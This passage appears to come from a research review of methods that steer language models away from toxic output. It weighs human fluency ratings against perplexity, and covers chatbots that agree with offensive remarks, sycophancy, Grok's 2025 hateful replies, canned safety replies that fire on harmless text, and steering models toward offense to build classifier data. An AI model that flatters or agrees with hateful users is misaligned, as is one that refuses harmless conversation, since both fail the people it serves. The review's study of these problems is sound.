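| PPLM, best of several drafts | 3.52 | 44.0 | 3.29 | 46.6 |

Topic steering lowered fluency by 0.21 points, a small drop but probably a real one, since each average covers 420 texts. Sentiment steering lowered it by three-quarters of a point, a drop that did not show up in perplexity at all. Repetition is the likely cause, because the steered text also had a smaller share of distinct words and word pairs. In the last row, the program discards repetitive drafts and then picks the one its classifier rates best, which recovers two-thirds of the lost fluency.

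Dathathri and colleagues report that PPLM lowered the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% when prompts were built to provoke racist text. With one-word prompts that named a minority, the share fell for two groups and rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

Krause and colleagues collected quality ratings for detoxified text. They took their prompts from the openings of Jigsaw comments, keeping those that were hard for a separate classifier to label as toxic or non-toxic. Raters scored 100 texts per model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high).

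| Method | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, guide trained only to predict text | 1.13 | 3.25 |
| GeDi, guide also trained to classify text | 1.17 | 3.44 |

The lowest possible toxicity score is 1, so GeDi removed 60 to 70% of the toxicity that raters saw. The guide that had also learned to classify comments produced the best-written text, scoring 0.21 higher than unsteered GPT-2. I would not rely much on that gain, because it is a little under two standard errors if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8. When the same researchers steered GPT-2 XL toward four news topics, quality fell slightly for every topic, from an average of 3.50 to 3.41. Unsteered GPT-2 XL's score ranged from 3.23 to 3.63 across these tests, so the choice of prompts mattered more than the steering.

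Krause and colleagues' way of generating text probably also helped GeDi. Their program penalized words already used and then always chose the most likely token, so it never picked an odd word by chance. When Liu and colleagues sampled from GeDi instead, its perplexity was more than twice that of unsteered GPT-2.

### Choosing between two texts

Liu and colleagues had crowd workers directly compare DExperts' continuations of 120 non-toxic prompts with those of GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and a GPT-2 trained further on clean text. Each prompt supplied two pairs for each of these four alternatives, giving 240 comparisons per alternative and 960 in total. Three workers judged each pair, saying which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, or that the two were equal.

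Human judges rated DExperts' text as less toxic more often than any rival's. The margin over GPT-2 was 10% (presumably percentage points), and the judges found the two equally fluent, although DExperts' perplexity was 27% higher.

In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on 200 samples and took the majority vote of three raters. Their method, CriticControl, trains a small network to predict from unfinished text how a classifier will score the finished text. It then multiplies each candidate token's probability by the ratio of the prediction with that token to the prediction without it. Raters found the resulting text less toxic than GPT-2's and almost as fluent, and they preferred it to DExperts' text for both toxicity and fluency.

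CriticControl may have beaten DExperts on fluency partly because of sampling. The CriticControl study sampled from the ten most likely tokens, while the DExperts study used nucleus sampling, which often admits many more. Unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 11.3 in the CriticControl study and 25.5 in the DExperts study.

In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) had a small chatbot write several replies to each prompt, used a classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and trained the chatbot to make the unsafe replies less likely than the safe ones. Three raters per comparison then judged its replies to 100 prompts against those of five rival methods. They found Click's replies less toxic, but the fluency results were nearly even, at 18% to 18% against DExperts, 25% to 23% against GeDi, and 24% to 19% where the gap was widest. Raters called more than half of the pairs equally fluent.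 The study didn't include an unsteered chatbot, so it can rank the methods but can't show how much steering reduces fluency.

### Yes-or-no labels

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, asked raters to judge each text by itself. Their method doesn't use a classifier during generation. It runs Meta's OPT-6.7B twice at each step, once on the plain text and once with a sentence in front announcing that what follows is offensive. It then computes

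new probability ∝ P(token | text)² / P(token | announcement + text)

A token that the announcement makes twice as likely loses half its weight. This is the same calculation as anti-expert-only DExperts at strength 1, except that the anti-expert is the base model with a different prompt.

The prompts were the 1,000 most toxic in RealToxicityPrompts, a much harder set than Liu and colleagues used. Raters labeled 400 continuations from each method. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equal.

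| Raters judged the text | OPT-6.7B | PREADD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 56.0% | 43.8% | below 0.01 |
| Fluent | 61.5% | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| Relevant | 55.5% | 60.0% | 0.20 |

Toxic texts became 22% less common, close to the 20% drop in the average Perspective score. Pei and colleagues conclude that fluency and relevance did not decline. That's a fair reading of the p-values, but with a sample of this size, the true change in fluency could be anywhere from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 12.

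Pei and colleagues had first run a small pilot in which raters compared pairs of texts, and the results were less favorable to PREADD. On 100 continuations, raters found PREADD less toxic than unsteered OPT by 43% to 30%, but they found OPT more fluent by 41% to 32% and more relevant by 42% to 31%. The researchers dropped this design because a text that was much less toxic and only slightly less fluent would still be rated worse on fluency, even if readers would have accepted it on its own.

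This objection is reasonable if the question is whether the text is good enough, but less so if the question is whether steering does any harm, since a yes-or-no label misses any loss that leaves a text acceptable. The pilot was too small to settle this, because a gap of 9 points in 100 pairs is only about one standard error. Still, the results from both designs suggest a small loss of fluency, though they differ on relevance.

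### Human verdicts against perplexity

Human judgments and perplexity conflict most sharply in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022). Its method, ADLM, adds one transformer layer to a small GPT-2. The layer produces one set of logits for toxic text and another for non-toxic text, and ADLM penalizes every token that scores higher in the toxic set.

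Kwak and colleagues picked 20 prompts and took one continuation of each from ADLM, DExperts and GeDi. Forty-five people rated the 60 texts from 1 to 5 on four questions. ADLM averaged 2.24 for toxicity, 3.60 for grammar, 3.00 for coherence and 3.39 for overall fluency. Raters found its texts less toxic, more grammatical and more fluent than the other two methods' texts, and saw no difference in coherence.

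Yet its perplexity was far higher than that of DExperts. Kwak and colleagues put the difference at 109%, but their own results table gives 159.7 for ADLM and 95.6 for DExperts, which is 67% higher. (The table does contain the figure of 109%, as the amount by which steering raised ADLM's perplexity. The corresponding figure for DExperts is 53%.)

Even with the smaller number, the methods' writing ranks differently by human judgment than by perplexity. But the perplexity figures come from toxic prompts, where avoiding offense often means changing the subject, while the raters' prompts came from a set that was half non-toxic.

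The other studies show the same loose connection.

| Comparison | Difference in perplexity | Raters on fluency |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM (sentiment) against GPT-2 | −1% | 2.79 against 3.54 |
| PPLM (topic) against GPT-2 | +9% | 3.39 against 3.60 |
| CriticControl (sentiment) against GPT-2 | +9% | Preferred in 38% of pairs, against 44% |
| PREADD against OPT-6.7B | +10% | 56.5% fluent, against 61.5% |
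| DExperts against GPT-2 | +27% | Equal |
| DExperts against Click | +38% | 18% of pairs each |
| CriticControl (toxicity) against GPT-2 | +50% | Almost equal |
| ADLM against DExperts | +67% | ADLM more fluent |

The judges' verdicts, if anything, get better toward the bottom of the table, where perplexity rises most. The studies differ in too many ways for that pattern to mean much, but readers clearly don't always notice a rise in perplexity of 30% or even 50%.

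One reason is that a few terrible texts can raise an average a lot. Suppose 95 of 100 texts have a perplexity of 25 and the other five have 165. The average is then 32, about the same rise as with DExperts, although 95% of the texts are as good as before. Liu and colleagues noticed something like this in their sentiment experiments, where occasional extreme values made PPLM's average very high. Raters comparing single texts would seldom see such an extreme case.

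### Why large gains look small to people

Steering with DExperts cut the toxicity probability by three-quarters, but raters preferred its text to GPT-2's by a margin of only 10 points. Most of this contrast arises because the toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw one continuation from each model. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that the classifier exaggerated the improvement.

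A simple identity connects the two kinds of result. If a share p of one model's texts are toxic and a share q of the other's, then

(pairs where only the first text is toxic) − (pairs where only the second is) = p − q

Pairs in which both texts are toxic, or neither is, don't affect the margin if raters split them evenly. If every prompt were equally risky, DExperts' share of toxic continuations would be only 2.4 points below GPT-2's, and a rater who agreed perfectly with Perspective would have favored DExperts by the same amount. The expected margin would be larger if the risk were concentrated in a few prompts, but a 10-point margin is still not a disappointing result. Raters could also prefer one of two texts that both score below 0.5, a difference that the toxicity probability does not count.

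The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. Most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with or without steering, so raters have little reason to prefer one over the other. PREADD's prompts were so provocative that more than half of the unsteered texts were toxic, and raters saw a drop of 12 points. The margin in its pilot was 13 points, which fits the identity well.

The results of CriticControl's sentiment experiment are harder to dismiss. Steering raised the share of movie reviews classified as positive from 57% to 90%, so raters should have favored the steered text by 33 points if they agreed with the classifier. They found the steered text more positive in 41% of pairs and the unsteered text more positive in 36%, a margin of 5 points. CriticControl also led GeDi by 6 points according to the classifier, but had no lead among raters.

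Kim and colleagues suggest that people have trouble saying which of two positive texts is more positive. This could explain the tie with GeDi, but not the result against GPT-2, since judgments on equally positive pairs should have cancelled out. A more likely explanation is that the steering signal and the evaluation both came from a DistilBERT classifier trained on the same movie reviews, apparently the same one. Part of the gain may then have come from text that this classifier rated as positive but people didn't find especially positive.

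### How far the ratings can be trusted

The finding of equal fluency rests on only 240 pairs, so a difference of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. The standard error of DExperts' margin over GPT-2 is about 3.5 points if raters called 70% of the pairs equal, and 6.4 if they called none equal. Its 10-point margin in toxicity is therefore between 1.6 and 2.9 standard errors. The larger sample in PPLM's topic experiment, 420 texts per method, helps explain why the clearest small loss of fluency turned up there.

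The number of raters in the ADLM study is misleading because they judged only 20 texts. Forty-five people can establish quite precisely how readers feel about those texts, but a few lucky continuations could change the average, so the ratings can't show that 20 other texts from the same model would have done as well.

Raters also disagree with each other a good deal. For Click, Zheng and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 for fluency and 0.47 for topicality, where

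kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose raters choose each of two texts 20% of the time and call them equal the other 60%. Two people answering at random in these proportions would agree in 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 44% of cases. A kappa of 0.44 then means that the raters actually agreed in about 69% of cases. Ratings with this much agreement are usable but noisy, and Liu and colleagues report no agreement figure. Such noise tends to pull comparisons toward a tie, which in these studies looks like a good result for fluency.

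The questions put to raters often mix fluency with coherence. For both CriticControl and Click, raters had to say which text was more "grammatically correct and coherent", which is hard to answer when a steered text is grammatical but incoherent. Raters scored the two separately for ADLM, but the coherence scale described the middle score as a similar topic "but not fluent", so the coherence score still partly depended on fluency. The distinction matters because in PREADD's main test, which measured fluency and relevance separately, fluency fell while relevance rose, although neither change was statistically clear.

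Raters may also judge text to be better written because it is pleasant. With GeDi, quality went up as toxicity went down. With PREADD, raters found more texts relevant even though an automatic measure of similarity to the prompt fell from 0.272 to 0.253. When Liu and colleagues steered negative prompts toward positive continuations, raters judged the result more fluent and more topical than GPT-2's own text. This explanation is only a guess, and CriticControl is a counterexample, since raters found its positive reviews less fluent than the unsteered ones.

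Finally, the texts were short. DExperts and ADLM generated at most 20 tokens and PREADD generated 32, so many texts stopped mid-sentence. Raters called almost 40% of the unsteered OPT texts not fluent, and the abrupt endings may be one reason. Repetition and drifting off the subject, two of the more common ways steering fails, need longer texts to show up.

With these reservations, the studies suggest that moderate steering seldom made short texts noticeably less fluent. The 2021 DeepMind study fits this pattern, with quality differences of at most 4%. PPLM's sentiment steering is a clear exception, as are the tweet continuations in Xu and colleagues' study, where crowd workers noticed a loss of quality. None of this evidence covers the very high steering strengths at which perplexity rises several-fold.

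### Language models as judges of fluency

In these seven studies, the largest model whose steered text people rated for fluency was OPT-6.7B, released in 2022. For newer models, researchers have mostly used other language models to rate fluency. In the 2026 CausalDetox study, for example, GPT-4o mini rated fluency, and the human raters judged only toxicity.

The best evidence that a model judge's ratings are sound is that they closely matched Macocco and colleagues' own blind ratings. But they had steered their texts toward topics, not away from offense, and many of the bad texts were endlessly repetitive. A model that can detect a sentence repeated ten times may be much worse at telling whether a polite continuation sounds slightly forced. Even people agree only moderately on comparisons that close.

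Model judges may also weigh offense and style differently from people. In Park's comparison of rewrites, people's preferences depended on how offensive the original text was, but the two model judges' preferences hardly did. A model judge could therefore match people's preferences on average and still misjudge the most offensive texts, which steering has to change the most.

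## Can a polite reply still be offensive in a conversation?

A polite reply can still offend by agreeing with an offensive remark. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Reddit. A user wrote, with a swear word, that religious people who think God lets them do whatever they want are psychotic, and a chatbot answered, "Thank you for saying what I was thinking!" The reply is friendly on its own, so a classifier that is given only the reply has no basis for flagging it.

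### What a classifier misses when it reads only the reply

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, measured how badly classifiers do on replies that are unsafe only in context. They collected about 11,000 pairs of a message and a reply, mostly from Reddit, with some replies written by chatbots. Their example is "I think so", which is harmless on its own but offensive as an answer to a racist generalization. They call this toxicity agreement. The collection also covers other kinds, such as replies that ignore a hint of suicide.

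The table shows F1 scores (in percent) for picking out the unsafe replies and the safe ones.

| Classifier | What it reads | F1, unsafe replies | F1, safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 48.1 | 53.5 |
| Perspective | Reply only | 11.5 | 70.2 |
| Perspective | Message and reply | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Detoxify | Reply only | 9.9 | 70.4 |
| Detoxify, trained further on these pairs | Message and reply | 79.0 | 80.8 |
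| New classifier trained on these pairs | Message and reply | 84.7 | 86.8 |

Perspective's very poor result of 11.5 is partly due to how Sun and colleagues built the collection. Annotators first read each reply alone, and only those that seemed harmless were kept. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often Perspective would fail in everyday use.

Giving Perspective the message along with the reply helps less than it seems to. Many of the messages are toxic themselves, so Perspective gives the combined text a high toxicity score whether the reply endorses the message or objects to it. That would explain why F1 on the safe replies falls from 70.2 to 58.8.

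A classifier trained on the pairs does far better, with an F1 of 94.5 on toxicity agreement. I would discount that score somewhat. Sun and colleagues got most of their labels for this category from another classifier, which detects agreement and was right in about 93% of the cases they checked. The new classifier may have learned to imitate the old one. The new classifier also scored 80.9 when given only the reply, probably because nearly every message in this category was toxic, so any sign of agreement was enough to identify the category. In ordinary conversation, such a classifier might flag agreement with a harmless remark.

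### How often people and chatbots agree with offensive remarks

To measure how common this is, Baheti and colleagues took 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half of them chosen because a classifier had labeled the last comment offensive with high confidence. They added two replies to each thread, one from DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, and one from GPT-3. Five crowd workers per thread then marked which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with the earlier ones. A label was applied if at least two of the five workers chose it.

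People agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. Both chatbots were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. In 5 million more threads, which the researchers labeled with their own classifiers, Reddit users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones.

Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, which leaves the replies to those who approve. Approving replies therefore don't show that most readers liked the comment. But a chatbot trained on the replies has no data from the silent readers, so it learns that the usual answer to an insult is to join in.

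The labels are noisy. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for offensiveness and only 0.22 for agreement, and the two-vote rule is lenient. If each worker wrongly marked a neutral reply as agreeing 10% of the time, at least two of five would do so for 8% of such replies. But these mistakes would inflate both the 42% and the 13%, so they can't easily explain the gap. The combined labels also closely matched a careful annotator's labels on 40 threads.

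Most of the chatbots' offensive replies insulted somebody directly rather than agreeing with something offensive, but often without swearing. Annotators found 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive, and only about six of those contained a word or phrase from a list of 378 bad ones. Listed words or phrases appeared in 40% of GPT-3's 389 offensive replies and 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. DialoGPT's makers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which seems to have taught it to avoid offensive words more than offensive opinions.

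### Steering a chatbot away from agreement

Baheti and colleagues then tried to steer DialoGPT. They used their classifiers to label 5 million threads, kept only the confident labels, and assembled about 250,000 threads for each experiment. They found only about 10,000 replies that disagreed, so they discarded them, leaving agreeing and neutral replies.

The researchers compared two kinds of further training. In one, the model was trained on all the replies, each with a control token for its label, and the researchers supplied the "safe" or "neutral" token at generation time. In the other, it was trained only on the wanted replies. They tested both methods on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment and used the classifiers to score the results.

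| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agree | Replies with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unsteered | 29.6% | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Safe token | 29.6% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| Neutral token | 17.4% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Safe and neutral tokens | 20.6% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Trained on safe replies only | 16.0% | 18.4% | 4.0% |
| Trained on safe, neutral replies only | 18.2% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Blender | 19.6% | 24.2% | 7.8% |
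| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

The safe token did not reduce the rate of offensive replies. One likely reason is that the training for it included about 100,000 offensive replies, while the model's earlier training text had been filtered and contained few of them. The rise in profanity is consistent with this. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) report a similarly weak effect in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. When they used a safe token with Blender, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot from Facebook, the share of its replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%.

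The neutral token reduced offensive replies much more than the safe token did. For the neutral token, Baheti and colleagues used only threads in which every comment was safe, so the reduction probably came from the clean training data rather than from the token itself.

Training only on safe replies nearly halved the share of offensive replies, from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. The rise is about two standard errors, so it could be chance. It would also make sense if "safe" means that a reply sounds pleasant, since agreeing is pleasant. Blender's results fit this explanation. Facebook had trained it further on polite conversations meant to teach it empathy, among other things, and it agreed with offensive comments more often than any other model in the table. Sun and colleagues also found that Blender was the safest of three chatbots on everything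 except toxicity agreement.

Only the training that asked for both qualities, safe and neutral, clearly lowered offense and agreement together.

### What human raters made of the replies

Two annotators read replies to 250 of the offensive threads and judged whether each reply was plausible (made sense in the thread), agreed with the last comment, and was offensive. A third annotator settled disagreements.

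| Model | Plausible | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unsteered | 65.2% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| Trained on safe, neutral replies only | 77.2% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| Safe and neutral tokens | 84.0% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Blender | 91.2% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% |

Training on safe, neutral replies cut offensive replies by 29% and agreement by 19%. The drop in offensive replies is about two standard errors, and the drop in agreement is only about one. The control tokens had almost no effect on either.

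The stance classifier showed larger drops in agreement than the human raters reported. It showed a 35% drop from training on safe, neutral replies and a 17% drop from the tokens, where the raters saw none. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the same classifier was used to choose the training replies.

Both steered models' replies made sense more often than unsteered DialoGPT's, by 12 and 19 percentage points. Strong steering tends to damage text elsewhere, so the most likely explanation is the extra training. The steered models went through their training threads three times, and those threads came from the same kind of Reddit conversation as the test. Unsteered DialoGPT did not have this extra training. A fair comparison would include a copy trained on equally many threads with no selection and no tokens, which the experiment lacked.

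The two steered models provide slight evidence that the training made replies more plausible. The model with control tokens changed less in offensiveness than the other but gained more in plausibility. Its training set was also larger and more varied because it included the unwanted replies. If avoiding offense made replies sensible, the other model should have gained more.

Guided decoding also differs in that it overrides the model's choice of individual words, which can lead to odd wording. Here the model learned from whole replies written by people and then generated text without intervention. So the result doesn't contradict the evidence that guided decoding can reduce fluency, and it isn't evidence that steering improves coherence.

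The annotators applied the label "plausible" generously. In one thread, where users were insulting a man called Blake, they accepted "A true epic underdog story" and a question about eating at a place called Gracie's as plausible replies. Both count as neutral and inoffensive, but most readers wouldn't see either as an answer. The annotators also agreed much less about plausibility (a kappa of 0.40) than about stance (0.74) or offensiveness (0.76).

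### Why chatbot replies are hard to classify

The best offensiveness classifier in the study had an F1 of 0.714 over all comments, but 0.673 on GPT-3's replies and 0.489 on DialoGPT's. If it made as many false positives as false negatives on DialoGPT's replies, it missed about half of the offensive ones, and about half of the replies it flagged were inoffensive.

Baheti and colleagues attribute the classifiers' trouble with chatbot replies to incoherence. A chatbot's reply can look like normal English but have no clear meaning, so there may be no fact about whether it is offensive. Annotators judged about 25% of DialoGPT's replies implausible, compared with 12.5% of GPT-3's, which matches the order of the F1 scores. Annotators also agreed less about whether chatbot replies were offensive (alpha of 0.32) than about whether human comments were (0.45).

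I find this convincing as a direction, but the 0.489 is shaky. The test set held 15% of the threads, which would include only about 27 offensive replies at DialoGPT's overall rate.

The weakness matters because steering applies a classifier trained mostly on human comments to a kind of text that was rare in its training data. If the base model is often incoherent, some of the measured drop in offensiveness may just be noise in the labels.

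### Changing the subject

A chatbot can also avoid agreeing by declining to answer. Xu, Ju and colleagues built a system around Blender in which a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the system discards the draft and sends a canned reply. They tried two kinds, a bland apology for not knowing what to say and a proposal to change the subject to a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones.

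Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the published version of the same work. A user said that he made fun of old people because they were gross. Ordinary Blender replied, "Old people are gross, I agree", and added that it liked to play with its dogs in the park. With the safety classifier, it suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

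The researchers tested the system by having crowd workers try to provoke several chatbots into saying something offensive, then having each model answer at a fixed point in 180 of these conversations. Human raters found 55% of ordinary Blender's replies acceptable, compared with 94.4% with the best classifier added. That classifier had trained on similar hostile conversations and read earlier messages as well as the latest one. The earlier messages contributed little. On this kind of conversation, the full version had an F1 of 80.8, compared with 78.3 for a version that read only one message at a time and about 61 for classifiers that had never trained on such conversations.

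To measure engagement, the researchers had crowd workers read two conversations and say which partner they would rather talk to for a long time. One partner was always ordinary Blender. The last two rows use no classifier at generation time, because the researchers trained the chatbot to produce the canned reply itself.

| Version of Blender | Workers who preferred it | Workers who preferred ordinary Blender | Share of replies that changed the subject |
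|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier, change of subject | 47% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Older classifier, change of subject | 55% | 45% | 4.9% |
| Trained to change the subject | 46% | 54% | 0.0% |
| Trained to apologize | 40% | 60% | – |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Xu, Ju and colleagues conclude that changing the subject is more engaging than a bland apology, and that their best system is safer without being less engaging.

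The last column undermines the first conclusion. It shows that the canned reply almost never came up in the conversations the workers judged, which were friendly chats. The model trained to change the subject never did, so its result doesn't show whether people like a sudden change of subject. The ratings do support the claim that a good classifier seldom interrupts a harmless chat. Only the older classifier interrupted noticeably often, and the workers didn't seem to mind.

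When the researchers gave a version of the model trained to change the subject 2,000 rougher conversations from Reddit, it changed the subject in 95.8% of its replies, although their classifier flagged only 16.5% of what people had actually written there. False alarms occur in polite conversation too. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) reports that a dialogue safety classifier flagged Blender's remark "I'm not much of a wine drinker", perhaps because it mentions alcohol. Baheti and colleagues object to canned replies for this reason, and would prefer a chatbot that can gently argue against an offensive remark.

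Word-by-word steering at least lets the chatbot stay on the subject. Zheng and colleagues tested it on the same collection of hostile conversations, using a smaller Blender model and a classifier trained on that collection. The figures below give the share of conversations in which at least one of 25 replies was unsafe.

| Method | At least one unsafe reply | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
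| Further training on safe replies | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 8.92 | 0.40 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |

GeDi produced few distinct word pairs, which suggests that its 25 replies were nearly identical, much like a canned reply. Click's lead is probably overstated, because the classifier that counted unsafe replies also supplied Click's training labels. Training on safe replies did worst here, although it was the best method in Baheti and colleagues' experiment. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because they measured offense differently and Zheng and colleagues didn't report results for the unsteered chatbot.

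### Agreement in the chatbots of 2025 and 2026

Recent research mostly treats unwarranted agreement as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists the forms researchers have studied: agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in personal conflicts, supporting the user's politics, and failing to question how the user frames a problem. The list doesn't include agreeing with offensive remarks, though some of these forms are similar.

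One such case comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) cites evidence that human commenters often point out the writer's fault, while models of GPT-4's generation tend to reply with sympathy and not mention it. DialoGPT, as described in 2021, agreed with offensive comments because people on Reddit did, but these newer models are more agreeable than the people on Reddit. The paper attributes this tendency to training on human approval and notes that larger models can be more prone to it.

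Users are divided about sycophancy in chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of the discussions of ChatGPT were positive and about 9.5% expressed serious concern, for instance that it supports harmful statements. A developer who trains a chatbot on what users like will therefore get conflicting feedback about agreement.

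The clearest recent case of a chatbot agreeing with offensive users is Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted replies so hateful that xAI apologized. Willison (2025) quotes the company, which attributed the replies to instructions telling Grok to reply like a human and to "follow the tone and context" of the user. As a result, Grok reinforced whatever hate speech was already in the thread. These replies weren't polite, but they arose much as DialoGPT's did, from matching what other users said. Grok did this because of a few lines of instructions, rather than by learning it from millions of Reddit threads as DialoGPT had.

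The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested current models in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Both people and AI models assessed the more than 25,000 chats in the study. In one task, the researchers asked models to summarize an article denying the Holocaust and provide talking points supporting the article. Models scored higher for refusing and explaining why than for complying. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* gives the results out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

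The spread shows that a current chatbot need not go along with offensive users. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model agreed with them, because the index also measures whether models recognize antisemitic and extremist ideas, and it includes bias against Zionism, where people disagree about what counts as offensive. The index also lacks Baheti and colleagues' comparison between replies to offensive remarks and replies to harmless ones, so it can't show whether today's models still agree more readily with the offensive ones.

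## What happens when output is steered toward offense?

Researchers can get a language model to write offensive text that readers mistake for human writing, but much of it is milder than they intended. The text helps train classifiers, though mostly to recognize other machine-written text. The methods that steer a model away from offense can also steer it toward offense, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge for PPLM and Saglam and Kalogerias for TIDE.

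### Why researchers want offensive text

Researchers steer models toward offense mainly to train classifiers. Text collected from the web covers some groups far better than others. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labeled posts and the ten least common for 2.7%. Many collections also mention minorities mainly in hostile posts. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites one in which over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic. A language model can write as many harmless sentences about each group as hateful ones, so that a classifier doesn't learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate.

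In an early attempt, described in *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020), researchers trained some copies of GPT-2 on hate speech and others on harmless posts, and had each copy write 600,000 texts. Not all of the intended hate speech was hateful. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) used the same approach and added a classifier, which rejected about two-thirds of the intended hate speech in that study.

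Steering away from offense can also require a model that produces offensive text, such as the anti-expert in DExperts. Liu and colleagues point out that developers whose idea of harmful language differs from the usual one may have trouble finding enough toxic comments to train such a model.

### ToxiGen

ToxiGen contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3. Hartvigsen and colleagues intended half of them to be toxic and half to be harmless. Nearly all (98.2%) contain no swear words or slurs, because the team wanted to teach classifiers to recognize prejudice in polite language.

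GPT-3 wrote most of the statements by imitating example sentences. About 5% (14,174) came from ALICE, a method in which a classifier also steered GPT-3's choice of words. When the examples were hateful, ALICE favored words that the classifier scored as harmless, and when they were harmless, it favored words scored as toxic. This was meant to produce statements that the classifier would get wrong.

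Three crowd workers then judged each of 792 statements. The majority took 90.5% for human writing, with little difference between toxic (92.9%) and harmless (90.2%) statements. But GPT-3 had written every statement, so a worker who always answered "human" would have scored 100%. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on text from newer models, raters took only 59.0% for human writing. This doesn't mean the newer models write worse, because their texts were several times longer, which gives a reader more clues, and people in 2026 have seen a lot more AI writing. The same raters gave the texts 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for posts by people.

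The ToxiGen workers did not rate coherence, and their judgment that a person wrote a statement is weak evidence that it is coherent. They attributed to a person one statement that tells somebody to "quit trying to hyper-centrally control it", which hardly makes sense. People often write muddled comments online, so a muddled statement can still look human.

The intended labels were much more reliable for harmless statements than for toxic ones. In a larger check of 8,960 statements, workers agreed with the "harmless" label 90% of the time for ordinary GPT-3 text and 93% for ALICE, but with the "toxic" label only 58% and 67% of the time. At those rates, about 57,000 of the 137,000 statements labeled toxic aren't toxic by the workers' standard. The 94.5% figure in the paper's abstract is the share of statements already judged toxic that also counted as hate speech. Hartvigsen and colleagues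 released a second set of labels, predicted by a classifier trained on the workers' ratings, which may correct some of these errors.

### Steering one model in both directions

Few studies steer the same model both toward and away from offense and have people rate both results. Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT with control tokens for safe and offensive replies, but they used only the safe token in their tests.

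A small experiment in the ToxiGen study comes closest to a two-way test. Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write two statements from each of 125 sets of example sentences, one with ALICE and one without it.

| Examples | Direction of ALICE's steering | Workers agreed with the label, without ALICE | With ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 hateful sets | Toward harmless | 42 rated toxic | 25 rated toxic |
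| 63 harmless sets | Toward toxic | 60 rated harmless | 58 rated harmless |

Steering made hateful text clearly milder, lowering its average toxicity from 3.75 to 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering toward offense had almost no effect, with a difference of two statements that could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a program can raise a classifier's score by using words that trigger false alarms, without writing anything offensive. For ALICE this counted as success, because the aim was to fool the classifier.

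In the larger check, ALICE's statements from hateful examples were toxic more often than those from ordinary decoding, which complicates the first result. But the two methods used different examples in that check, so the small experiment is the fairer comparison.

ALICE's statements also had a much lower perplexity than the ordinary statements, 23.5 against 105.3. The classifier probably has little to do with this difference, because ALICE compares many possible sentences and keeps the most likely, while the ordinary statements came from random sampling.

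A well-measured test of steering in both directions is available for sentiment, but not for offensiveness. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large toward positive or negative text, using prompts that the unsteered model continued positively about half the time. A separate classifier judged the sentiment.

| Method | Positive, when steered positive | Negative, when steered negative | Perplexity, steered positive | Perplexity, steered negative |
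|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0% | 50.0% | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 45.8 | 45.9 |
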